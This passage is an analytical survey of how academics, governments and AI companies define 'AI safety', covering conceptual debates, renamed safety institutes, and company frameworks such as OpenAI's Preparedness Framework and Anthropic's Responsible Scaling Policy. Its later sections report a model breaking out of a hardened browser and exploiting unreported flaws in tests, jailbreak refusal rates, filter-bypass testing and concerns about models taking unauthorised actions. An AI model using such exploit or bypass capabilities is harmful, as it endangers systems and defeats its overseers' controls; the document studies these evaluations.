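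Together these studies only partly support the claim about practice. One influential community treats preventing catastrophe as the point of AI safety, but a great deal of research under the same name deals with ordinary technical failure.

### The objection to engineering

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that if this means only that both disciplines try to prevent harm, it adds nothing to the Safety Conception. If it means that AI safety research must use engineers' methods, they argue, it excludes work that clearly belongs to the field. Their examples are philosophical arguments that intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, and proposals to license AI developers according to how much computing power they use for training.

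The argument works against a strict requirement about method, but it is hard to find anyone who imposes one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see it suggested in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and co-authors, who drew on safety engineering to bring safety and ethics researchers together, a goal close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own. Habli's definition doesn't prescribe a method either. A better target would be Fearnley and colleagues' practical argument for leaving out systemic harm, which uses the limits of a method to decide which harms count.

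### Why the broad concept might be the best one

Even if researchers use a narrow concept of AI safety, a separate argument is needed to show that they should give it up. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make that argument through conceptual engineering, which means judging a concept by how well it serves its purpose and revising it if necessary. They want a concept of AI safety to explain what unites the research everyone already counts as part of the field, and to help reduce the harm AI causes.

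They point out that most technical safety research uses existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason it gives instructions for making bombs, which is that its training text contained such material. If the field were only about future catastrophes, research on today's models would count only if researchers assumed that its lessons carry over to later systems. If two teams ran the same experiments, only the team that stated this assumption would be doing AI safety.

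That is a strong reason not to make catastrophe part of the definition, but a weaker reason to think that a shared aim is enough to make a field. Tyre chemists, trauma surgeons and campaigners for lower speed limits all try to reduce harm from cars, but they work in separate fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a discipline as a recognisably cohesive community of researchers, and Roytburg and Miller's results suggest that the people who study harm from AI do not yet form one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that they are recommending cohesion, not reporting it. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The case for a single field would then depend on whether having one would reduce harm.

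Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", people choose projects and expert advisers solely by how much they contribute to reducing harm from AI. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only catastrophic harm from future systems matters, and in the "Engineering Scenario", only projects that use engineering methods qualify. They expect the Safe Scenario to prevent the most harm, because nobody in it rejects a useful project for an irrelevant reason. They also worry that under a narrow definition, companies could talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation.

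The comparison favours the broad concept from the start, because the Safe Scenario assumes an institution that judges merit perfectly, and such an institution would do well under almost any name. Real funders may prefer to fund work on harms that have visible victims or that frighten wealthy donors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not show that a broader name would correct such preferences. They also write as though AI safety were the only field working on harm from AI. If another field had its own money and access to ministers, and used them to deal with biased lending, a narrow AI safety field could ignore lending without leaving anyone worse off.

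### The case for separate names

People who want a narrow field can build on this point about specialisation. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI risks for more than a decade. Yudkowsky said that "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from making sure that banks use AI to make fair loans. He thinks it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on existential risk, suggested more mildly that people who are worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

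Yudkowsky's two projects call for different kinds of work. A bank can count the customers it refused, compare groups, correct its model and compensate the people it treated unfairly. Researchers have no past human extinction to study and could not remedy one afterwards, so they have to rely on theory, forecasts and experiments with weaker systems. A team that is good at one kind of work may be bad at the other. A separate name can also protect a budget. If donors give money to "AI safety" to prevent extinction, and the term expands to cover every harm, the money may move to problems that are easier to measure without anyone having argued that extinction matters less.

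Another argument is political. A participant in a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti that a broad definition combines inherently political subjects, such as content moderation, with non-political ones, such as preventing bioweapons. If conservatives came to regard AI safety as "woke AI", they might oppose both.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry about neglect by saying that catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority, and that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work. That is true by the terms of their scenario, but they suspect it would not come first. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears has good reason to be nervous about a field whose leaders hold that suspicion. Yudkowsky goes further and guesses that researchers on bias are broadening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction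 efforts", but Albergotti's article contains no evidence of such a plan.

Separate names are hardest to justify for harms that fall between Yudkowsky's two examples. The same trick may get a chatbot to produce both hate speech and weapons instructions, and one team may be able to block both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that some supposed catastrophes, such as the permanent loss of democratic control, are larger versions of harms that researchers on social issues already study. Two names would divide this work arbitrarily. Isolation also has drawbacks. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result.

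Both sides appeal to history. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the foundational work on safe algorithms always had a broad definition of safety and that others were now trying to narrow it. Albergotti reports that, for most of the preceding decade, "AI safety" was an informal term among a small group worried about catastrophe, while people working on bias saw themselves as part of other fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider the Catastrophic Conception as old as the phrase. Nelson's and Albergotti's accounts are compatible if Nelson is describing the work and Albergotti the label, but neither account settles what the label should mean now.

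### Which experts the field needs

Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had already argued for a broader field in *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in the journal *Science* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wrote that only a sociotechnical approach, which considers a system together with the society around it, could limit the present and potential dangers of advanced AI. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they wrote that making advanced AI safe also means reducing the risks to human rights, social justice and democracy.

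A reader can accept the claim about method without accepting the longer list of harms. Someone who cares only about AI-assisted bioweapons still needs to know how laboratory suppliers check their customers and what mistakes tired technicians make. That research would be sociotechnical, even though it covers a narrow range of harms. A statistician could also study discrimination by comparing error rates, without considering the institution that uses the software.

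The best-known examples of narrow expertise causing harm support the claim about method. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger criticised the British government for recruiting mainly technical experts before the Bletchley summit. They recalled that engineers had designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, so women died in crashes at much higher rates, and that during the Covid pandemic pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, failed to detect dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients. In both cases the designers had overlooked differences between the people who would depend on their products. Even a traditional safety engineer would count these harms, because they were physical. The examples show that preventing injury takes more than technical knowledge, but not that an injustice which injures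 nobody is a safety problem.

Vallor and Luger also question whether safety should be the ultimate goal of AI governance, and ask whether readers would trade justice, human rights or democracy for it. Their question is a problem for anyone who wants "safety" to include all of these, because a critic who thinks a government has sacrificed civil liberties for safety needs a meaning of "safety" that doesn't include civil liberties.

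In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford University that brought together AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted afterwards that much AI safety work still leaves out community advocacy groups, which may have significant knowledge to contribute.

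### What a change of name would settle

If everyone adopted Yudkowsky's two names, some of the disagreement would disappear, because nobody would have to argue about whether a fair-lending audit is AI safety. A clearer label might also ease one of Kasirzadeh's worries. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, she warns that a narrow focus can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations.

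Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever people call it. They are concerned about how institutions divide money and influence. Lazar and Nelson raised a similar concern in 2023, when they observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models.

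Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that focusing on unlikely catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention from people whom AI is already harming. They do not try to decide whether it is correct. It would be correct if the same money would otherwise have gone to reducing present harms, but not if the donors would have spent it on preventing pandemics. They also describe an opposing complaint, the "scoping argument", that engineers cannot easily turn a demand for justice or inclusivity into a change to a model. Settling these arguments would take evidence about budgets and working methods, since neither is about the word "safety".

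Even if people agreed on a name, they could also disagree about which projects should come first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to rank projects by how much harm they prevent, which requires a common scale. Suppose one project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and another would stop a bank from wrongly refusing 8,000 loans. With about eight billion people alive, the extinction project would save 8,000 lives on average, and most funders would choose it. But nobody can check the one-in-a-million figure. If the true reduction were one in a trillion, the project would save 0.008 lives on average, and the loan project would look like the better choice. Both projects count as AI safety under the Safety Conception, which provides no way to choose between them.

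## What governments mean by AI safety

A government that writes a safety law or funds a safety institute has to decide which harms to prioritize. Officials in Washington, California, London and Brussels have set different priorities since 2022.

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) listed five protections that every American should have. The first begins "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems", and the second "You should not face discrimination by algorithms". The first principle also covers some discrimination. *Safe and Effective Systems*, the White House's explanation of that principle, gives the example of a moderation system that silenced Black people who had quoted racist messages to criticise them. It also describes cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, so the drivers lost a bonus. Neither case involved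 an injury. A third example is a model for predicting sepsis, used at hundreds of hospitals, that performed worse than its designer claimed and raised so many false alarms that it caused "alert fatigue".

The White House addressed all five parts of a safety claim. Besides this wide range of harms, it wanted developers to consider people affected by a system they never use, and to test the system in realistic conditions with the people who operate it. The minimum standard was for the system to perform at least as well as whatever it replaces, which is often a person. For evidence, the White House asked for tests before release, monitoring afterwards, and evaluation by outsiders whose access the developer could not revoke without good reason. A weakness of the human baseline is that a bank's chatbot could meet it while giving worse advice to customers who write in Spanish, if the bank's staff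 already did the same. Only the second principle would rule out that unequal treatment. None of this was binding, but the White House offered it as a basis for later standards.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would also have created legal duties, but for far fewer harms. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, it concerned AI that could help create weapons of mass destruction, or cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or crimes it committed by itself. Because no model could yet do these things, according to the supporters, the bill needed another way to identify dangerous models. One test in an early version, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, was whether training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Governor Gavin Newsom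 vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Colorado had passed a law against AI discrimination that May, and Inside Global Tech expected the two measures to serve as competing templates for the country if Congress did not act. The two legislatures had in effect adopted the separate names that Yudkowsky recommends.

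The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines AI safety much more broadly, as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms may be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological, social or economic. This definition is very close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, but officials deliberately did not specify an acceptable level of risk. They wrote that the institute's evaluations were not pass/fail tests and that the institute did not aim to designate any system as "safe".

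"Safety" has two meanings in the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published the same month. In one paragraph, the signatories list safety alongside other concerns such as human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy. In the next, they attribute the safety risks of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Tasioulas's complaint about the Declaration's breadth does not fit that second passage, where bias and privacy are separate matters. The signatories, who included China and the United States, did not agree on an acceptable level of risk and left each country free to classify risks according to its "national circumstances".

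Under the EU's AI Act, companies have a set of duties for any system labelled "high-risk", and the system must pass a conformity assessment before they can sell it (Guo and Zhang, 2026, *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*). The harms it covers include violations of fundamental rights. The Act also forbids some uses because legislators judged the risk unacceptable (Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). A separate category, "systemic risk", applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The phrase has a different meaning in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. According to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), systemic risks in that report come from the broad effects of AI on society, and not only from frontier models.

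### Safety as a boundary object

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, combined many of these meanings. As Wang reads it, safety in the order seems to include civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign actors who train models. Wang explains this breadth by describing "AI safety" as a boundary object, a term loose enough for different communities to cooperate around it without agreeing on its meaning, so a civil-rights lawyer and a biosecurity official could both support the order.

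Wang's main example is the contrast between the Blueprint and SB 1047. A developer could comply with the bill and still fail the Blueprint's first principle. Following the Blueprint also would not stop a developer from releasing a model that causes a catastrophe. The bill was not meant to address the bad advice that the bank's chatbot gives in Spanish, provided the chatbot gives no help with weapons, but the White House would have wanted the bank to fix it.

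Wang attributes the difference partly to operating conditions. In Wang's view, the Blueprint follows safety science and deals with risk in normal use, while SB 1047 responded to malicious actors and other dangers outside most users' experience. But in the Blueprint, the White House also told developers to look for "risks resulting from purposeful misuse", and gave the example of a device for finding lost belongings that stalkers used to follow their victims. The two documents differ more clearly in how large a harm must be to count. The Blueprint covers harm to a single stalking victim, whereas SB 1047, as its supporters described it, would not have covered a cyberattack that did $400 million of damage.

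Vice President Kamala Harris objected to that emphasis on size at the time of the Bletchley summit. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes this as a question about whom safety is for. Someone who fears human extinction can answer that it is for everybody, since everybody would die. Drawing on the scholar Lucy Suchman, Wang is suspicious of this "everybody", because a system can benefit people in general while its normal operation harms a marginalised group. Harris's question shows that a government can spend its whole safety budget on protecting humanity and still leave this woman without help, though it doesn't show that a deepfake is as bad as extinction.

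The loose meaning is useful. China, the United States and the EU could probably not have signed a declaration that specified whose rights count or how much risk is tolerable. Wang also values the ambiguity because it keeps the meaning of safety open to public argument. But it lets people present policies with other aims as safety measures. American export controls on advanced chips, for example, are mostly about competition with China, but officials can win over people who fear powerful AI by describing the controls as a safety measure. Wang complains that this hides the trade-off, since rising tension with China may increase the danger as much as the controls reduce it.

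Wang's idea of AI safety as a boundary object suits declarations better than laws. A court can't enforce a boundary object, so the drafters of SB 1047 had to specify a sum of money and a number of operations. Those thresholds made it clear which harms fell below them, and people who cared about those harms had less reason to support the bill.

### Safety and security

Officials have also increasingly replaced "safety" with "security". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, as Habli does. It defines a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure system as one that withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

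They explain why this matters with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message. If noise changes a letter, the checksum no longer matches and the receiver knows that something went wrong. But an attacker who changes the message can also calculate a new checksum, unless the calculation requires a secret key. A protection that works well against accidents can therefore be useless against an attacker. The failure rates that safety engineers rely on have the same limitation, because someone who wants a brake to fail will look for the conditions in which it does.

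Misuse is hard to classify this way. Lin and colleagues treat it as a safety problem when a user relies on a model's mistaken medical advice, and as a security problem when an attacker bypasses a model's filters to make it write malicious code. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and gets it, nobody has attacked the system, so it has not failed on their definition of security. The user intended the harm but the developer did not, so whether the outcome was "unintended" depends on whose intentions count. The stalker's tracking device is even harder to classify, because it worked as its makers designed it to.

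Another approach is to use "safety" for protecting people from AI and "security" for protecting AI from people. The UK government did this in 2023, including deliberate harm under AI safety and using "AI security" for protecting models and systems from attackers who might disrupt them or steal from them. Lin and colleagues find a similar usage in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose definition of safety includes preventing the use of AI for "nefarious purposes". This approach puts the weapon request and the tracking device under safety regardless of intent. Its drawback is that it groups accidents with attacks, which call for different methods and often different experts. Safety and security also overlap in practice, as when a hacker takes over a car and crashes it.

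Even careful writers switch between these meanings. Segun and colleagues say in a footnote that safety concerns unintended harm, but they count malicious use among the safety risks Africa faces. They also describe AI safety as a concern with threats to "the security of both humanity and the environment".

### The renamed institutes

When the UK government named the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are mostly harms that people cause with the help of AI, which the government had previously classed as misuse and placed under safety. "Security" in the institute's name means national security and protection from crime, whereas in the British definitions of 2023 it meant defending AI systems against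 hackers.

The clearest loss from the institute's remit was bias. The announcement said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been one of its first evaluation priorities, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. Matt Clifford, who represented the Prime Minister in preparing the Bletchley summit, told a UK parliamentary committee that officials "very much see" bias and discrimination "as dimensions of safety". Freedom of speech was not on the 2023 list of priorities, so excluding it changed little.

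In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, said that his department was still working on bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination. But AI companies had promised priority access to their systems to the taskforce that became the institute, and researchers in other programmes would not necessarily get the same access. Loss of control also remained a government concern. Kyle cited the warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves", and said that the country must not ignore them.

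In the announcement, Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Neither statement fits the remit published in 2023, but both could be accurate if the staff had in practice done little work on bias. Comparing the institute's publications from before and after February 2025 would test that. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne said some safety work, such as preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, appeared to be continuing.

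In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, was more critical. It saw the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that such models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own. The turn was less sudden than this suggests, because the 2023 plan was already for the UK institute to draw on the defence and national security community. By June 2026, the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office and described its mission, without using the word "safety" or "security", as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

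In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Its evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden backdoors in foreign AI and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list of its tasks mentions neither bias nor loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also sets a standard of evidence that would have been hard to meet for loss of control in 2025, when the worst fears concerned systems that nobody had built.

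The centre remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and would work through voluntary agreements with developers. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the change as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". That is a fair description of the testing for weapons and cyberattacks, but defending American companies against foreign regulation is hard to call safety work in any of the senses above.

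Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had passed for national security for too long. Four months earlier, Chris Sestito of the AI security company HiddenLayer had told Axios he worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Albergotti had reported a similar concern. The American work on weapons continued under a new name.

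### The vocabulary of the EU, the US and China

Guo and Zhang tried to measure how much official meanings of "AI safety" differ. They collected laws, executive orders and strategies from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a 15-word window along each text and recorded which words appeared together. Guo and Zhang then gave each pair of words a score, which is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they only appear together.

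The words with the strongest ties to "safety" differed in each place. The Chinese word is *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word most closely tied to "safety" | health | robustness | stability |
| Score | 0.517 | 0.383 | 0.242 |
| Windows containing that word | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Of these, windows that also contain "safety" | 715 | 14 | 128 |

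Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the US and China are governing different things under the same name. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it obstructs coordination even when governments sincerely want it.

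The American finding is very weak. A word in the middle of a text falls inside 15 successive windows, so "robustness", with a count of 15, probably appeared only once. The same is true of "reliability", which came second. Judging by the scores, the American material came to only about 2,000 words after cleaning, compared with roughly 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China. The scoring method also favours rare words that occur near "safety". By simple frequency, the better match is "harm", which appears in 147 of the 280 American windows that contain "safety". "Right" is one of the best-connected words in the American network and has a higher score there (0.367) than in the European one (0.306), which counts against Guo and Zhang's claim that American safety is tied to technical performance instead of rights.

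The link between safety and health in the EU is based on far more text, although words can appear together without sharing a meaning. European legislators often write of "health, safety and fundamental rights", and they may well regard these as three separate things. Chinese uses a single word for safety and security, so some of the fusion that Guo and Zhang attribute to the Chinese state may come from the language.

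Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal and that officials may enforce something else. Their American sample also includes an executive order that is no longer in force. The study supports the conclusion that governments' official texts associate safety with different concerns, but it does not establish that cooperation is structurally blocked. Two countries can agree on a brake test for lorries even if one regulates lorries as products and the other as a source of traffic. Wang would expect governments to manage such limited cooperation without a shared definition. Guo and Zhang accept that governments can agree on words, but doubt that the agreement survives once each has its own procedures to follow.

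### African priorities

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied governments that mostly import frontier AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, and added the AI strategies of the Union and thirteen countries. They judged the collection too small and varied for computer analysis, so they read and graded every document by hand.

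Governments divide AI safety into proximate and structural safety. Proximate safety covers near-term risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance and algorithmic bias. Structural safety covers slower and larger dangers, including the concentration of power in a few states or companies and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

Every national strategy received the highest grade for its emphasis on economic development. Grades for safety varied much more: Nigeria and Morocco were rated high, while six of the thirteen countries, including Egypt and Senegal, were rated low. The risks that governments discussed were mostly near-term. Some governments sounded more cautious in their strategies than in public. Ethiopia's strategy received a medium-high grade for safety, but its public statements received a low one. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026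 that "Our slumber worries me more than AI". A government in that position has to weigh the risk of adopting AI against the risk of falling further behind. The American and British definitions do not include this comparison.

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to AI safety. The size of the apparent gap depends on the definition. The British definition of 2023 includes disinformation, bias and lost jobs, so by that definition a government that worries about them is paying attention to AI safety. The claim that structural risks are largely absent is also questionable, because Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms, which seem to be examples of the concentration of power they have in mind. Iluobe and Selvan are more persuasive about the countries with low grades, whose strategies give little prominence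 to either kind of risk.

Segun and colleagues, most of whom work at African institutions, also find little activity. Only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete work on safety, accuracy or reliability, and no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Their list of harms differs from those of the American and British institutes. It includes dependence on foreign companies for data centres and models, a shortage of computing power, and the environmental costs of AI, which they say fall disproportionately on the continent. They want evidence from tests in more than 25 African languages.

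Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions, partly because of weaker infrastructure and greater linguistic diversity. They also report that only one African country takes part in the international network of institutes. A health ministry in a country outside the network might want to know whether a chatbot is safe for rural clinics. It could read the results of British or American tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but it would learn very little from them about whether the chatbot gives sound medical advice in the patients' own language.

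## How AI companies define a safe model

The company that trains a model is usually the first to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Companies explain what they mean by safety in blog posts and policy papers, and some have also published rules for deciding when to hold a model back. The rules are more informative than the general explanations because they are specific enough for a company to break.

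### What companies write about safety

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, companies selected using data on the most widely used chatbots. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and collected the top 25 results from each. The 75 documents were 38 updates (such as announcements of new committees), 28 opinion pieces, and 9 pages of guidance or research. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording gives some people authority and makes some arrangements seem normal. Two of them drafted a list of labels, such as "Enforcement Limitations", and refined it on random samples before one of them labelled the whole collection.

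The companies accept some responsibility for safety, but they also expect governments to provide guidance and users to follow the rules, report problems and avoid trusting a model too much. They are much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify actual harm. For example, a reader of these documents would not know who would have to answer for it if a bank's chatbot gave ruinous advice.

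The companies also support regulation, within limits. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments not to change liability law until thorough research had shown that existing law fails. De and colleagues conclude that the companies invite outsiders to take part while keeping the power to set priorities. Some of the quotations can be read more charitably. Anthropic said it wanted surgical rules because burdensome or illogical ones could discredit the regulation needed to prevent catastrophes, and Google wrote that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic".

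De and colleagues also find that companies describe safety as a process that never ends, in which they look for risks, test the model, restrict it, release it and learn from what happens. OpenAI argues that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse a new system. It therefore releases systems gradually to a widening group and corrects them as it goes. It adds that society needs time to adjust, and that people can contribute more to decisions about AI once they have used it. Google argues that the risks will change as AI gains new abilities and uses.

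This argument is reasonable and fits Habli's view that safety takes continual adjustment. De and colleagues worry that the approach leaves room for failure, since a company can treat any accident as one more lesson. In aviation, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, manufacturers keep learning from accidents, but they must also prove that a new aircraft is airworthy before it carries passengers. This suggests that continual improvement needs a similar point at which an AI company must stop if the evidence is not good enough.

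The study describes the companies' rhetoric better than their conduct. De and colleagues began with a broad idea of safety that included accountability, equitable access and transparency, so someone who uses the engineers' definition may not regard weak accountability as a gap in a company's idea of safety. A search engine's ranking determined which documents they read, and most of the quotations from Google come from two of those documents. They stopped collecting documents in July 2025, before the decisions described below.

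### How a threshold becomes a decision

A safety framework is a company's policy for managing dangerous abilities in its models. The company names an ability, sets a capability threshold (a level at which it must add stronger safeguards), and tests each new model against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the company adds the safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

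Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI grades dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September Astra became the first model it graded Critical.

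Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its threshold cautiously.

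OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical grade, but the grade required the company to protect against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, strengthened its monitoring and trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Because Astra still did not refuse every attempt, OpenAI also relied on separate filters and gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. It then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

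Under this definition, a model can count as safe even if it would be extremely dangerous without its safeguards. The final step involves much more judgement than the earlier ones. The engineering standard IEC 61508 attaches a failure rate to each of its levels, whereas "sufficiently" has no number. Another company could accept all of OpenAI's test results and still decide that one failure in twelve was too many.

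The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar structure. It defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that Anthropic had not justified these numbers. A company that set a higher threshold for deaths could place the same model in a lower risk category. She also pointed out that the definition considered each model separately, although several models together might cause harm that none could cause alone, and that the word "directly" excluded indirect contributions to disasters such as an arms race.

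By 2026, Anthropic had separate thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the company's thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research, so the company may have judged two of its models by different versions of the same threshold.

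### Harms without a threshold

Few harms have thresholds. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the "tracked categories" are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up the development of better AI. OpenAI also tests for many other problems. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health advice, mental health, false statements and users under 18, all separate from the chapter on preparedness. No heading in the nine chapters before the preparedness chapter mentions bias or discrimination.

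OpenAI tends to judge the untracked harms by comparing a new model with its predecessor. For example, it reported that Astra applied "age-appropriate safety boundaries" more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that Astra is good enough for a fourteen-year-old.

Companies have a practical reason to set capability thresholds for biological weapons but not for discrimination. Few people can build a biological weapon, so it makes sense to ask how capable a model must be to remove that obstacle. Giving worse advice to customers who write in Spanish takes no special ability, and a more capable model may do less of it. A capability threshold is therefore the wrong tool for discrimination, but a company could limit the outcome instead, as American employment law does with its 80% test for selection rates. For example, it could refuse to release a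 model whose advice was more than a stated amount worse in one major language than in another. Companies that set no such limit are making a decision about priorities, although they may also fear that any single measure would be a poor one.

### When Anthropic would pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (both 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

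The rewrite changed what Anthropic treats as an acceptable risk. Under the old pledge, whether to pause depended on the company's own model and safeguards, but now it also depends on how close its rivals are. Suppose Anthropic trains a dangerous model it cannot yet protect properly. It might pause if its nearest competitor is a year behind, but continue with the same model and safeguards if the competitor is a week behind.

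The new rule is easy to defend if the competitor is less careful, because a pause would then only give the lead to a company more likely to cause harm. But every company can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them pauses. The company also estimates its own lead, which is a conflict of interest because it would profit from continuing.

The rewritten policy relies instead on published goals and arguments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one completed goal, to build an internal method of finding ways past its weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and finished in October. Outsiders can check such a goal against its deadline, but Anthropic's wording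 did not require the company to stop training anything if it missed the deadline.

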